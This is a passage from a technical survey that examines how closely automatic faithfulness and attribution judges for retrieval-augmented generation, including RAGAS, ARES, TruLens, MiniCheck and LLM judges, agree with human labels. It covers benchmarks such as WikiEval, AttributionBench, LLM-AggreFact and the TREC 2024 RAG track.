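The RAGAS paper's evidence that its scores agree with human judgments comes from WikiEval, a dataset Es and colleagues made for this purpose. They selected 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022 and had ChatGPT write a question about each page's introduction. ChatGPT then answered each question twice, once with the introduction and once without it.

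Two annotators saw both answers and chose the more faithful one. They agreed about 95% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. RAGAS gave the higher score to the answer they preferred in 95% of the comparisons. Two simpler methods did worse. ChatGPT matched the annotators' choices 72% of the time when it graded each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 10, and 54% of the time when it ranked the two answers directly.

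AIS raters judged each answer on its own, while the RAGAS annotators chose between two answers, which doesn't require deciding whether either is good enough. If RAGAS gave 0.4 to a fully supported answer and 0.3 to an invented one, it would agree with the annotators on that pair but score the first answer far too low. ROC AUC has the same weakness because it also measures only how answers are ranked.

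The pairs were also easy to judge. One question asks who directed the film *Oppenheimer* and who plays the title role. ChatGPT names Christopher Nolan and Cillian Murphy when given the Wikipedia text, but James Cameron and Tom Cruise without it. All the questions concerned events after the model's training data ended, so answers written without a passage were often bound to contain made-up facts. Real RAG errors are usually smaller, such as a wrong date in an otherwise supported answer.

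With 50 pairs, sampling error alone gives the 95% a range of roughly 85% to 98%. WikiEval is reasonable evidence that RAGAS can distinguish an answer that uses the passage from one written without it, but poor evidence that people would accept 80% of the statements in an answer that scores 0.8.

### RAGAS-style verdicts on single statements

Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *ragR*. They rebuilt four of RAGAS's metrics for the programming language R, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and asked 30 questions about each of three texts: an anatomy textbook, a UNESCO policy brief on social media, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Two annotators then independently judged the 383 statements that the software had extracted from the answers, without seeing GPT-4o mini's verdicts.

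In the table, "accepting everything" is how often a judge that always answered yes would have agreed with the annotators. This rate follows from the published agreement and kappa figures, which imply that the annotators rejected 6% to 8% of the statements.

| Text | Statements | Annotators with each other | Judge with annotators | Accepting everything | Kappa, annotators | Kappa, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
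| Anatomy textbook | 131 | 95.4% | 90.1% | 94% | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Policy brief | 175 | 95.4% | 93.1% | 94% | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| *Alice* | 77 | 96.1% | 90.3% | 92% | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Rehman and colleagues describe the judge's agreement with the annotators as strong to very strong. They attribute the low kappas to lopsided labels. They also report Gwet's AC1, a statistic less sensitive to this imbalance, which ranges from 0.89 to 0.93 for the judge.

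Imbalanced labels are only part of the explanation. The annotators judged the same imbalanced set of statements, yet their kappas with each other were 0.60 to 0.75. They mostly agreed on which statements were unsupported, but the judge found few of these. For the policy brief, the figures imply that the annotators rejected about 11 of the 175 statements on average, while the judge rejected about one, which the annotators had accepted.

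A support score exists mainly to find unsupported statements, so this is a serious weakness. The averages hide it quite well:

| Text | Mean faithfulness, annotators | Mean faithfulness, judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| Policy brief | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| *Alice* | 90.6% | 88.9% |

The judge missed almost every error in the policy brief, but the brief's average is only 3.1 points too high. The direction of the bias changes from text to text, as it does with the TRUE classifier.

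Every question in the test had an answer in its source, which left few unsupported statements to find. GPT-4o mini both wrote and judged the answers, and stronger models might do better. The results don't show how well the software split answers into statements, because the annotators judged statements it had already extracted. They also don't test rankings, since each text had only one system.

### TruLens on human-labelled claims

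Snowflake's benchmark also uses judgments of single claims. Snowflake tested TruLens, with GPT-4o as the judge, on about 11,000 examples from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people labelled claims as supported or unsupported. It also ran MLflow's faithfulness metric and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a model trained to check claims, for comparison.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
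|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruLens groundedness | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| MLflow faithfulness | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

TruLens' precision of 0.78 means that more than a fifth of the claims it accepted were unsupported according to the human labels. TruLens beat MiniCheck on precision, recall and F1, as Snowflake emphasizes, but MiniCheck has a slightly higher kappa, so the two look about equal.

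TruLens reached these results only after its developers revised the prompt. Snowflake's *Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad* reports a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.88 for the earlier prompt. The developers chose the RAGTruth dataset for the revision because the judge accepted too many unsupported claims on it. An automatic optimizer then rewrote the prompt to reduce these errors, adding a warning to "be cautious of false positives". On the full test set, wrongly accepted claims fell from 2,504 to 1,088, while wrongly rejected ones rose only from 561 to 624.

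The developers tuned and tested the prompt on different parts of LLM-AggreFact, but both parts come from the same 11 datasets, so the new prompt may have picked up some of their labelling conventions. The gain could be smaller on a company's own documents. Snowflake also found that LLM judges were generally more lenient than people, which is consistent with the errors that GPT-4o mini missed in the policy brief.

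### How ARES corrects an average

ARES combines a judge's verdicts with a few human ones to try to remove the judge's bias. The method comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals from a model's predictions without assuming that the model is accurate.

Suppose the judge labels $N$ answers that no human has rated. For another $n$ answers there is both a judge's verdict $f$ and a human verdict $Y$, where 1 means supported and 0 means unsupported. The corrected estimate is

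$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} (Y_j - f_j)$$

The estimate is the judge's average on the unlabelled answers plus a correction, which is the average of the human verdict minus the judge's verdict on the labelled ones. If the judge is too lenient, the correction is negative and lowers the estimate.

For example, say a judge accepts 680 of 1,000 unlabelled answers, or 68%. The developer also has 200 labelled answers:

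| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: supported | 112 | 8 | 120 |
| Humans: unsupported | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

Humans accepted 60% of these answers and the judge accepted 66%, so the corrected estimate is 68 − 6 = 62%. Using the judge narrows the 95% confidence interval from ±6.8 points with the 200 human labels alone to about ±5.9 points.

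The correction does not make the judge more accurate. The judge was wrong about 28 of the 200 labelled answers (14%), so it is probably wrong about some 140 of the unlabelled ones, with around 100 wrongly accepted and 40 wrongly rejected. The correction subtracts the difference of 60 from the total number accepted, but it does not identify which answers were misjudged, so it does not help anyone who wants to block unsupported answers before users see them.

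The formula works only if the labelled answers are a random sample of the same kind of answers as the unlabelled ones, because a judge that is six points too lenient with one system may be too strict with another. ARES's procedure also carries a small risk. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the same human labels to decide when to stop training the judge and to measure its errors, so the judge may look slightly better on those labels than on new answers, which would make the correction too small.

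### ARES on the AIS labels

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested answer faithfulness on two of the four AIS datasets, using 200 human labels from each for the correction. Each label records a human judgment of a single answer rather than a choice between two answers.

| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable according to humans | 45.8% | 85.9% |
| ARES's corrected estimate | 47.8% | 83.5% |
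| Judge's accuracy on single answers | 62.5% | 84.0% |
| Answers tested | 707 | 510 |

They left out ToTTo because it involves tables, and QReCC because it supposedly focuses on summarizing passages. The second reason is puzzling, because that description fits CNN/DM, which they kept, better than it fits QReCC.

Both estimates are within 2.5 points of the human average. Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that ARES can reliably distinguish faithful answers from hallucinated ones, but the last two rows of the table don't support this. On CNN/DM, a judge that accepted every summary would have been right 85.9% of the time, more often than ARES's judge. On Wizard of Wikipedia, a judge that rejected everything would have been right 54.2% of the time, not far below the 62.5% for ARES's judge.

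The averages may be accurate mostly because of the human labels. With 200 random labels and no judge, the typical error would be about 2.8 points on Wizard of Wikipedia and 2.0 on CNN/DM, close to ARES's own errors.

Under the formula above, the judge probably made these estimates less precise. The variance of a single human label is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that humans accept. If the judge is wrong about a share $e$ of the answers and its average is off by $b$, the variance of the human-minus-judge difference is $e - b^2$. The judge can help only if this variance is smaller than that of the human labels. On CNN/DM, $e$ is 0.16 and $b$ can't be larger than $e$, so the variance of the difference is at least 0.134, compared with 0.121 for the human labels. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the judge could help only if nearly all its mistakes went in the same direction.

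A later version of the method avoids this problem. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that evaluators can multiply the judge's verdicts by an adjustable weight $\lambda$ in both terms. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. With a weight of 0, the estimate is the human average. A well-chosen weight gives a poor judge little influence and makes the estimate at least as precise as that average.

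### Rankings without accurate verdicts

ARES's ranking results cover the relevance of passages and answers to the question, but not faithfulness. Saad-Falcon and colleagues created nine artificial systems for each of six datasets by mixing good and bad examples in known proportions, from 70% to 90% good. ARES then ranked the systems on each kind of relevance. The researchers could not test faithfulness this way because they had no human-labelled unfaithful answers for these datasets. Their ranking of real RAG systems and ARES's reported accuracy lead over RAGAS also cover only the two kinds of relevance.

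These rankings still show that ARES can order systems almost perfectly even when its judge is wrong about most single examples. In one test, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained the answer-relevance judge on questions from Natural Questions and applied it to the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Its accuracy on single examples was 28.4%, far worse than guessing. Kendall's tau, which measures how many pairs of systems are in the right order, was 0.89, meaning that ARES misordered only two of the 36 pairs among the nine systems.

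This is possible because a correct ranking only requires the judge's average score to be higher for better systems. For example, if 80% of answers are good, a judge that accepts 11% of good answers and 2% of bad ones is right only 28.4% of the time, because it rejects almost everything. But its average score, the share of answers it accepts, still rises with the share of good answers, from 8.3% for the weakest of the nine systems to 10.1% for the strongest.

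The correction's effect on the rankings is less clear. ARES used 300 human labels for all nine systems together, and subtracting the same average error from every system's score wouldn't change their order. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the correction improved the ranking in eight of 12 tests and left it unchanged in the other four, so it must have affected the systems differently. The paper describes the correction only in words and doesn't explain how it did this.

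They also tried replacing the human labels with 500 labels from GPT-4, which lowered tau in most of the tests, by up to 0.17. With these labels, the correction moves the estimate towards GPT-4's average verdict, so any leniency in GPT-4's labels stays in the score.

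## How the judges compare with human labels across datasets

Most of the tests so far compared one judge with one set of labels, often chosen by the judge's own developers. For example, Yue and colleagues got their 85% for GPT-4 on New Bing answers, and Bohnet and colleagues checked AutoAIS on short answers to Google searches. These figures come from different labels and kinds of text, so a developer can't use them to choose between judges. That choice requires a test in which several judges rate the same outputs.

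### AttributionBench

Li and colleagues built AttributionBench in 2024 from seven datasets. The familiar ones are Attributed QA, ExpertQA, BEGIN and AttrScore's New Bing answers. The other three are LFQA (long answers to "Explain Like I'm Five" questions), Stanford-GenSearch (answers from four AI search engines) and HAGRID (GPT-3.5 answers that cite Wikipedia).

Some datasets originally had yes-or-no labels, some had a category for partial support, and AttrScore had its own three labels. Li and colleagues counted full support as "attributable" and everything else as "not attributable", so a partly supported claim gets the same label as an invented one, as it would under AIS. They then sampled equal numbers of examples with each label, so a judge that always gives the same answer is right half the time.

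They used 13,322 examples from four of the datasets for training and another 1,610 from the same four for testing. A second test set has 1,686 examples from BEGIN, HAGRID and the New Bing answers, which were left out of the training set. They tested the TRUE classifier that Google released and AttrScore's 3B Flan-T5 and 7B Alpaca judges, first unchanged and then after fine-tuning on the training set. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The last three columns show scores on the datasets left out of training.

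| Judge | ExpertQA | Stanford-GenSearch | Attributed QA | LFQA | BEGIN | New Bing | HAGRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE classifier | 54.5 | 68.5 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 86.4 | 76.4 | 78.6 |
| AttrScore 3B | 55.7 | 64.6 | 80.5 | 71.4 | 78.9 | 76.3 | 68.6 |
| AttrScore 7B | 47.4 | 68.6 | 79.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 82.1 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4, explaining first | 59.2 | 71.7 | 82.2 | 80.2 | 77.5 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
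| TRUE classifier, fine-tuned | 57.1 | 81.8 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 91.5 | 81.4 | 77.3 |
| AttrScore 3B, fine-tuned | 56.8 | 81.0 | 82.5 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 85.1 | 76.6 |

Without fine-tuning, the TRUE classifier did about as well as GPT-4, and better than AttrScore's 3B judge on every dataset except ExpertQA. Fine-tuning raised its average by 5.0 points on the familiar datasets and 2.9 on the new ones. AttrScore 3B gained 9.6 points on both. The scores on the new datasets are higher on average, but that was already true before fine-tuning, so these datasets are probably just easier. (The paper's scores for two smaller Flan-T5 models on the new datasets are identical before and after fine-tuning, which looks like a copying mistake.)

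Judges with similar scores can make opposite errors. On ExpertQA, the unchanged TRUE classifier and AttrScore 3B score about a point apart, but the classifier rejected 55% of the attributable claims, while AttrScore accepted 65% of the unattributable ones. The classifier would therefore underrate a system, and AttrScore would overrate it.

Changing the instructions did not help much. Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 stricter prompts, which mostly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. Also showing it the question made it slightly worse, because it sometimes rejected claims that were supported by the evidence but did not quite answer the question.

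Li and colleagues also read 321 of GPT-3.5's errors. In 66% of them, the model missed or misread a detail. For example, it accepted the claim that a man became a traitor when the source described him as a party leader "who fell out of favor with the regime". Li and colleagues attribute another 26.8% to a difference in what the model and the annotators could see. Annotators had often read a whole web page, while the model got only an excerpt. The annotators had also read the earlier sentences of the answer.

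Some of these cases are debatable. One claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The excerpt says that by 2026 Ireland will not have been in "the finals" since a match 24 years earlier. The annotators accepted the claim, a decision Li and colleagues consider impossible to justify from the excerpt. But 2026 minus 24 is 2002, and AIS allows this kind of arithmetic, so the excerpt lacks only the name of the competition.

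### LLM-AggreFact and MiniCheck

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) introduced a new judge and LLM-AggreFact, the collection that Snowflake later used to test TruLens. LLM-AggreFact began with ten datasets and about 13,000 test claims. Tang et al. left out FActScore's biographies because the annotators who labeled them could search Wikipedia freely, so a label might depend on an article that the judge never receives.

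The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims the judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A judge that accepts every claim gets 50%, even if nearly all the claims are supported. The table orders the datasets by average document length. MiniCheck here is the Flan-T5 version with 770 million parameters, the best of the three in the paper.

| Dataset | Words per document | TRUE classifier | AlignScore | MiniCheck | GPT-4 |
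|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCheck-GPT | 100 | 69.0 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 79.9 |
| REVEAL | 103 | 87.2 | 85.3 | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 370 | 52.3 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| LFQA | 380 | 61.8 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 83.1 |
| ExpertQA | 506 | 55.6 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 59.2 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 563 | 54.6 | 52.4 | 69.9 | 66.7 |
| TofuEval, meetings | 915 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| TofuEval, interviews | 922 | 59.1 | 69.2 | 73.6 | 71.4 |
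| WiCE | 1,683 | 55.3 | 66.0 | 72.2 | 80.4 |
| ClaimVerify | 1,841 | 59.5 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 67.6 |
| Average | | 61.0 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 75.3 |

The TRUE classifier has the lowest average of all 18 judges in the paper, though it is the largest of the specialised ones. AttrScore is not among the 18.

MiniCheck leads mainly because of its training data. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 write documents in which a fact follows only from two sentences together. In one example, the claim is that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which holds 3,000 people. The document says that the stadium held 1,500 until a renovation doubled its capacity. A second document omits the renovation, so it no longer supports the claim. MiniCheck was trained on about 14,000 examples from this method and a related one, plus 21,000 ordinary entailment examples. Without the 14,000,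 its average fell from 74.7 to 59.9.

It is also cheap. Judging the whole test set cost $0.24 with MiniCheck, $7.39 with the TRUE classifier and $107 with GPT-4.

Tang and colleagues also tried splitting claims into atomic facts and accepting a claim only if the judge accepted every fact. This raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4. FActScore's splitting did not reliably improve verdicts on whole claims, though it may still help locate an error or find evidence.

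The TRUE classifier's poor result is partly due to how Tang and colleagues ran it. To fit it on their hardware, they split documents into pieces of about 350 tokens, so it never processed a longer document whole. Li and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 tokens. Both benchmarks draw on ExpertQA, LFQA and the same study of AI search engines (ClaimVerify in one, Stanford-GenSearch in the other), so the classifier's results on the two can be compared. AttributionBench has equal numbers of both labels, so ordinary accuracy there equals balanced accuracy.

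| Source of the labels | AttributionBench | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 54.9% | 55.6% |
| LFQA | 80.9% | 61.8% |
| AI search engines | 68.5% | 59.5% |

The samples differ, and AttributionBench uses excerpts instead of whole pages for the search engines, but the 19-point gap on LFQA is too large to be due to chance. Choosing the best cut-off for each dataset raised the classifier's average on LLM-AggreFact only from 61.0 to 62.9, so the cut-off does not explain the gap. Anyone who reuses the classifier should therefore treat the length of its input as part of the metric.

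The collection now has a public leaderboard and an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the best model is Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger relative of MiniCheck trained on data from Meta's Llama 3.1. It ranked ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which averaged 77.2 on the leaderboard, according to *HalluGuard* (2025), but scored only 60.9 on ExpertQA. These models are from 2024, so the ranking is a poor guide to how well newer language models perform as judges.

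### Eight scorers on the same labels

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, by Ding and two colleagues at Amazon Web Services, asks whether an evaluator can rely on a scorer for one dataset because it works on another. The paper uses AttributionBench's 1,610 test examples from the four familiar datasets and 2,150 labelled examples from HAGRID.

Five of their eight scorers had no training on entailment. One counts shared words, two compare the overall meaning of the texts with small language models (MiniLM and MPNet), and one blends word overlap with MiniLM. The fifth, BERTScore, matches each word of one text to the most similar word of the other. The remaining three are trained judges: MiniCheck, an NLI model trained partly on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and an NLI model trained on the general entailment dataset MNLI. These are their ROC AUCs, where 0.5 is chance:

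| Scorer | Attributed QA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.634 | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.539 | 0.752 |
| MiniLM | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.800 | 0.608 | 0.719 |
| MPNet | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.779 | **0.618** | 0.750 |
| Blend | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.828 | 0.603 | 0.722 |
| BERTScore | 0.692 | **0.909** | **0.838** | 0.569 | 0.793 |
| MNLI model | **0.904** | 0.531 | 0.822 | 0.565 | **0.800** |
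| FEVER model | 0.897 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.608 | 0.787 |
| MiniCheck | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.783 | 0.577 | 0.791 |

The MNLI model was the best scorer on Attributed QA and practically useless on LFQA, where BERTScore did best. Of the 28 pairs of scorers, 23 ranked in the opposite order on the two datasets.

The MNLI model that failed is RoBERTa-large, which has about 340 million parameters and is much smaller than the TRUE classifier. Ding and colleagues did not test the TRUE classifier, but its 80.4 on LFQA in AttributionBench suggests that it would not have failed in the same way. The result is also not evidence against entailment models in general, since the FEVER model and MiniCheck both did much better on LFQA.

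Some of the evidence is weak. LFQA has only 168 test examples. BERTScore's lead over the MNLI model there is far too large to be due to chance (95% interval 0.24 to 0.50), but its lead over MiniCheck could be due to chance. A test of whether the scorers' order depends on the dataset, after adjusting for dataset difficulty, was borderline (p = 0.053).

Ding and colleagues also did not rank systems, leaving that to future work. Even a scorer with an AUC of 0.53 could rank systems correctly, as ARES's weak judges did.

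### The cost of choosing the wrong scorer

To put a number on the problem, Ding and colleagues use regret, the AUC an evaluator loses by not having the best scorer for a dataset. For a scorer *s* and a dataset *d*,

$$\text{regret}(s, d) = \max_{t}\, \text{AUC}(t, d) - \text{AUC}(s, d)$$

where *t* ranges over all eight scorers. The MNLI model's regret is 0 on Attributed QA and 0.909 − 0.531 = 0.378 on LFQA.

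Now suppose an evaluator has human labels for three of the datasets but not for the fourth. An obvious rule is to take the scorer with the best average on those three. Applied to each dataset in turn, it gives the following:

| Dataset without labels | Scorer chosen | Its AUC | Best AUC | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed QA | BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.212 |
| LFQA | MNLI model | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.378 |
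| Stanford-GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.041 |
| Mean | | | | 0.172 |

Always using MiniCheck gives a mean regret of 0.044. Always using the MNLI model gives about 0.11, which is still better than the rule.

Comparing 0.172 with 0.044 is a little unfair to the rule, because identifying MiniCheck as the best fixed choice requires labels from all four datasets, while the rule used labels from only three. Having so few datasets also makes the rule less reliable, since one unusual result can dominate an average of three.

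Ding and colleagues' replication supports this reading. They ran the scorers on eight other datasets from LLM-AggreFact, with 7,336 examples. Again, no scorer was best on every dataset, and four were each best on at least one. But in the results they publish for six of the scorers, MiniCheck has the best average whichever dataset is left out. The rule would therefore choose MiniCheck every time, with a mean regret of 0.015 and a maximum of 0.099. Past averages seem to be a reasonable guide if there are enough of them, but they don't guarantee the best choice for the next dataset.

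A scorer can also have low regret and still perform badly. On ExpertQA, MiniCheck's AUC is 0.577, but its regret is only 0.041 because all eight scorers did badly.

Ding and colleagues recommend labelling a sample of the target data and comparing the scorers on it. This is also good advice for leaderboards, which often use one judge for years, as Vectara's has used HHEM since 2023. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues cite the limitations of current detectors as a reason for Vectara's newer work.

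### Long evidence, unfamiliar subjects or different labels?

Long evidence is the most likely explanation for the MNLI model's sharp drop in performance on LFQA. The model was trained on short examples, and Ding and colleagues count an average of 321 words of evidence in LFQA, compared with 103 in Attributed QA. Long answers alone do not explain the drop, because the model did best on HAGRID, whose answers are about as long as LFQA's but cite short quotes.

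The LLM-AggreFact datasets fit this explanation too. The MNLI model's AUC was 0.946 on REVEAL and 0.819 on FactCheck-GPT, both of which have documents averaging about 100 words. On the other six datasets, with documents of 370 words or more, it was between 0.49 and 0.68. The TRUE classifier shows the same pattern in the table above. Missing text explains part of the lower AUC on longer documents, because the MNLI model reads at most 512 tokens and some of these documents are several times as long. But it can't be the main reason for the failure on LFQA, where raising the limit from 256 to 512 tokens left the AUC almost unchanged (0.531 and 0.527).

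Other results don't fit an explanation based on evidence length. When Ding and colleagues compared examples with 89 to 180 words of evidence, the MNLI model still scored 0.934 on Attributed QA and 0.597 on ExpertQA. Within LFQA, it scored only 0.06 higher on short evidence than on long. It also scored 0.880 on BEGIN's film dialogues, whose sources average more than 200 words.

The length of the evidence is also uncertain. Li and colleagues report an average of 141 words for LFQA, nearly the same as for Attributed QA, while Tang and colleagues report 380. If the lower figure were right for the test examples, length could not explain any of the difference between the datasets. Long evidence probably makes entailment models perform worse, but it explains only part of the gap.

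How well word overlap predicts the human labels also depends on the kind of text. Counting shared words gets an AUC of 0.80 on LFQA and 0.63 on Attributed QA. Supported sentences in LFQA evidently reuse much of the evidence's wording, which helps BERTScore. On VitaminC, where a claim and its evidence may differ by one number, BERTScore got 0.596 and the MNLI model got 0.811.

Training on ExpertQA examples hardly improved the judges' scores on that dataset, so its specialist subjects may not explain why the scores are low. AttributionBench includes 4,442 training examples from ExpertQA, yet fine-tuning raised the TRUE classifier's score only from 54.5 to 57.1, and no fine-tuned judge scored above 61.8. The classifier's errors shifted toward accepting claims it should have rejected. It accepted 45% of the attributable claims and 36% of the others before fine-tuning, and 77% and 60% afterwards.

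In LLM-AggreFact's ExpertQA test set, 80% of the claims are supported. At that rate, a judge that accepted every claim would get an F1 of 0.89. This casts doubt on the large improvement that Malaviya and colleagues reported after fine-tuning, when the classifier's F1 reached 0.86. The classifier may have learned mostly that experts usually mark claims as supported, rather than how they decide.

The labels themselves better explain the ExpertQA results. The experts used background knowledge that is not in the evidence, and the AttributionBench researchers found that annotators and models often see different material. *Verifying the Verifiers* checked labels directly. It took 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact, and re-examined 344 where language models had argued convincingly against the label. Of these, 117 were mislabeled and 159 were ambiguous.

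ExpertQA contributed 50 examples labeled "attributable" and 50 labeled "not attributable". After the review, 57 of the 100 were attributable, 29 were clearly not, and 14 were ambiguous. At least seven claims therefore moved from "not attributable" to "attributable". A judge that correctly accepted these claims would have lost points under the original labels.

Both benchmarks also make the task harder by counting partial support as no support, so a judge has to detect a single unsupported detail in an otherwise supported claim. Annotators apply "full support" more strictly in some datasets than in others, so a judge with a fixed standard can't match all of them.

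### Newer language models as judges

Correcting the labels also changed which judges looked best. *Verifying the Verifiers* compares nine of them before and after the review. These are their macro-F1 scores for four:

| Judge | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| OpenAI's o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
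| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning distilled into Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |

Like the relabelling by Nahum and colleagues, this method somewhat favours language models. The ranking excludes the four models used to challenge the labels, but other language models tend to make similar judgments, while MiniCheck 7B is more specialised. The true gap between MiniCheck and o1 may therefore be smaller than four points.

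Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of the 12 language models in the study, and o1 with examples was the best judge overall. MiniCheck was weakest on claims that require several steps of reasoning, so a language model may be worth its higher price for those claims.

Ding and colleagues tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 120 examples from each of AttributionBench's four familiar datasets. They asked it to rate the support for each claim from 0 to 1. It returned a usable score for only 408 of the 480 examples, so the table also gives its AUC with every missing score set to 0.5.

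| Dataset | Usable scores | Opus 4.8 | Missing scores set to 0.5 | Best of the eight scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed QA | 101 | 0.918 | 0.892 | 0.904 |
| LFQA | 105 | 0.878 | 0.859 | 0.909 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 100 | 0.794 | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| ExpertQA | 102 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.618 |

Unlike each of the eight scorers, Opus 4.8 did not perform very poorly on any dataset. Its 0.73 on ExpertQA is the most interesting result because it means the labels there can't be mostly noise, and the other scorers must have missed something in the text.

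The last column is only roughly comparable with the others, because the eight scorers rated every example and Opus 4.8 rated only a sample. With about 100 examples per dataset, Opus 4.8's AUCs are uncertain by roughly 0.06 to 0.10 either way, so its small deficits on LFQA and Stanford-GenSearch could be due to chance. The saved data don't show whether the 72 missing scores resulted from refusals or technical errors. If the missing examples were harder than average, the unadjusted figures are too high.

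The set-up, however, put Opus 4.8 at a disadvantage. Ding and colleagues cut the evidence to 1,500 characters (around 250 words), less than the average in LFQA, and limited the reply to 20 tokens, so the model could not reason in writing before giving its score. It would probably have done better with all the evidence and room to explain. Even with these limits, it cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers, and its scores can change from one run to the next.

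## How consistent the human judgments are

Every agreement score counts a judge as wrong when it differs from the human label, but those labels came from very different groups of people. Google's AIS used trained, full-time annotators, with five rating each output. The people who designed AttrScore's labels also assigned them. FActScore used freelancers who mostly worked alone, and ExpertQA used specialists who sometimes relied on their own knowledge of the field. Even in Google's study, the experts were stricter than the trained raters. If two careful people would label the same answer differently, no judge can match both, so a judge's agreement with humans depends on who did the labeling.

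### Official assessors and GPT-4o at TREC 2024

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is an annual evaluation of search technology organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared NIST's assessors with GPT-4o, using material from 45 runs (a run is one system's full set of answers) on 36 topics, such as "how taylor swift's age affects her relationships".

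Each answer sentence could cite up to 20 passages. To cover more topics, the assessors and GPT-4o judged only the first one. They chose between three levels:

- *full support*, if the passage supports everything in the sentence
- *partial support*, if it supports only some of it
- *no support*, if it supports none of it

Full support scores 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Weighted precision is the average score over sentences with a citation, and weighted recall is the average over all sentences. If one sentence has full support, one has partial support and a third cites nothing, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.5.

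GPT-4o's prompt suggests asking whether it is accurate to say "according to the citation ..." before the statement. This closely resembles the AIS test, but the paper cites ALCE, RAGAS and ARES, not AIS. Thakur and colleagues took their three levels from ALCE and a study of AI search engines, so any borrowing from AIS was probably indirect.

The assessors labeled 22 topics from scratch and the other 14 after seeing GPT-4o's labels, which they could change. The correlations below come from a shorter account of the study, *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), and the kappas are calculated from its label counts.

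| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence–passage pairs | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o chose a higher level | 30.8% | 20.2% |
| Assessor chose a higher level | 13.2% | 7.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Kendall's tau across runs, precision | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Kendall's tau across runs, recall | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The from-scratch kappa of 0.33 is low, partly because three labels allow more disagreement than two. Under the AIS rule, which treats partial support as a failure, agreement would be 74% and kappa 0.47.

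The rankings agree much better, with a tau of 0.88, which means that GPT-4o and the assessors put about 94% of the pairs of runs in the same order. GPT-4o gave higher support scores, averaging 64% across all pairs compared with the assessors' 53%, but this had little effect on the order of the runs.

### Why editing raises agreement

Agreement was 16 points higher when the assessors could see GPT-4o's label. The label may have drawn their attention to support that they would have missed. But people also tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring, and accepting a plausible label takes less effort than disputing it. Anchoring can raise agreement without making the labels any better.

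Suppose an assessor working alone would disagree with the model on 44 of 100 pairs, but switches to the model's label on 16 of them after seeing it. Agreement rises from 56% to 72% whether or not those switches are correct. If the model was right about eight of the 16 and the assessor about the other eight, the assessor's accuracy stays the same. If the model was right about only four, accuracy falls by eight points.

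The TREC data can't show how large each effect was, because the assessors didn't judge any topic both ways and the 14 edited topics may have been easier. But the pattern of disagreements suggests that assessors deferred to the model on close calls. Disagreements of one level, such as partial against full support, fell from 36.6% of pairs to 20.4%, while disagreements between full and no support hardly changed (7.4% and 7.6%). Deferring on close calls is reasonable, but those are the cases where an independent human opinion is most useful.

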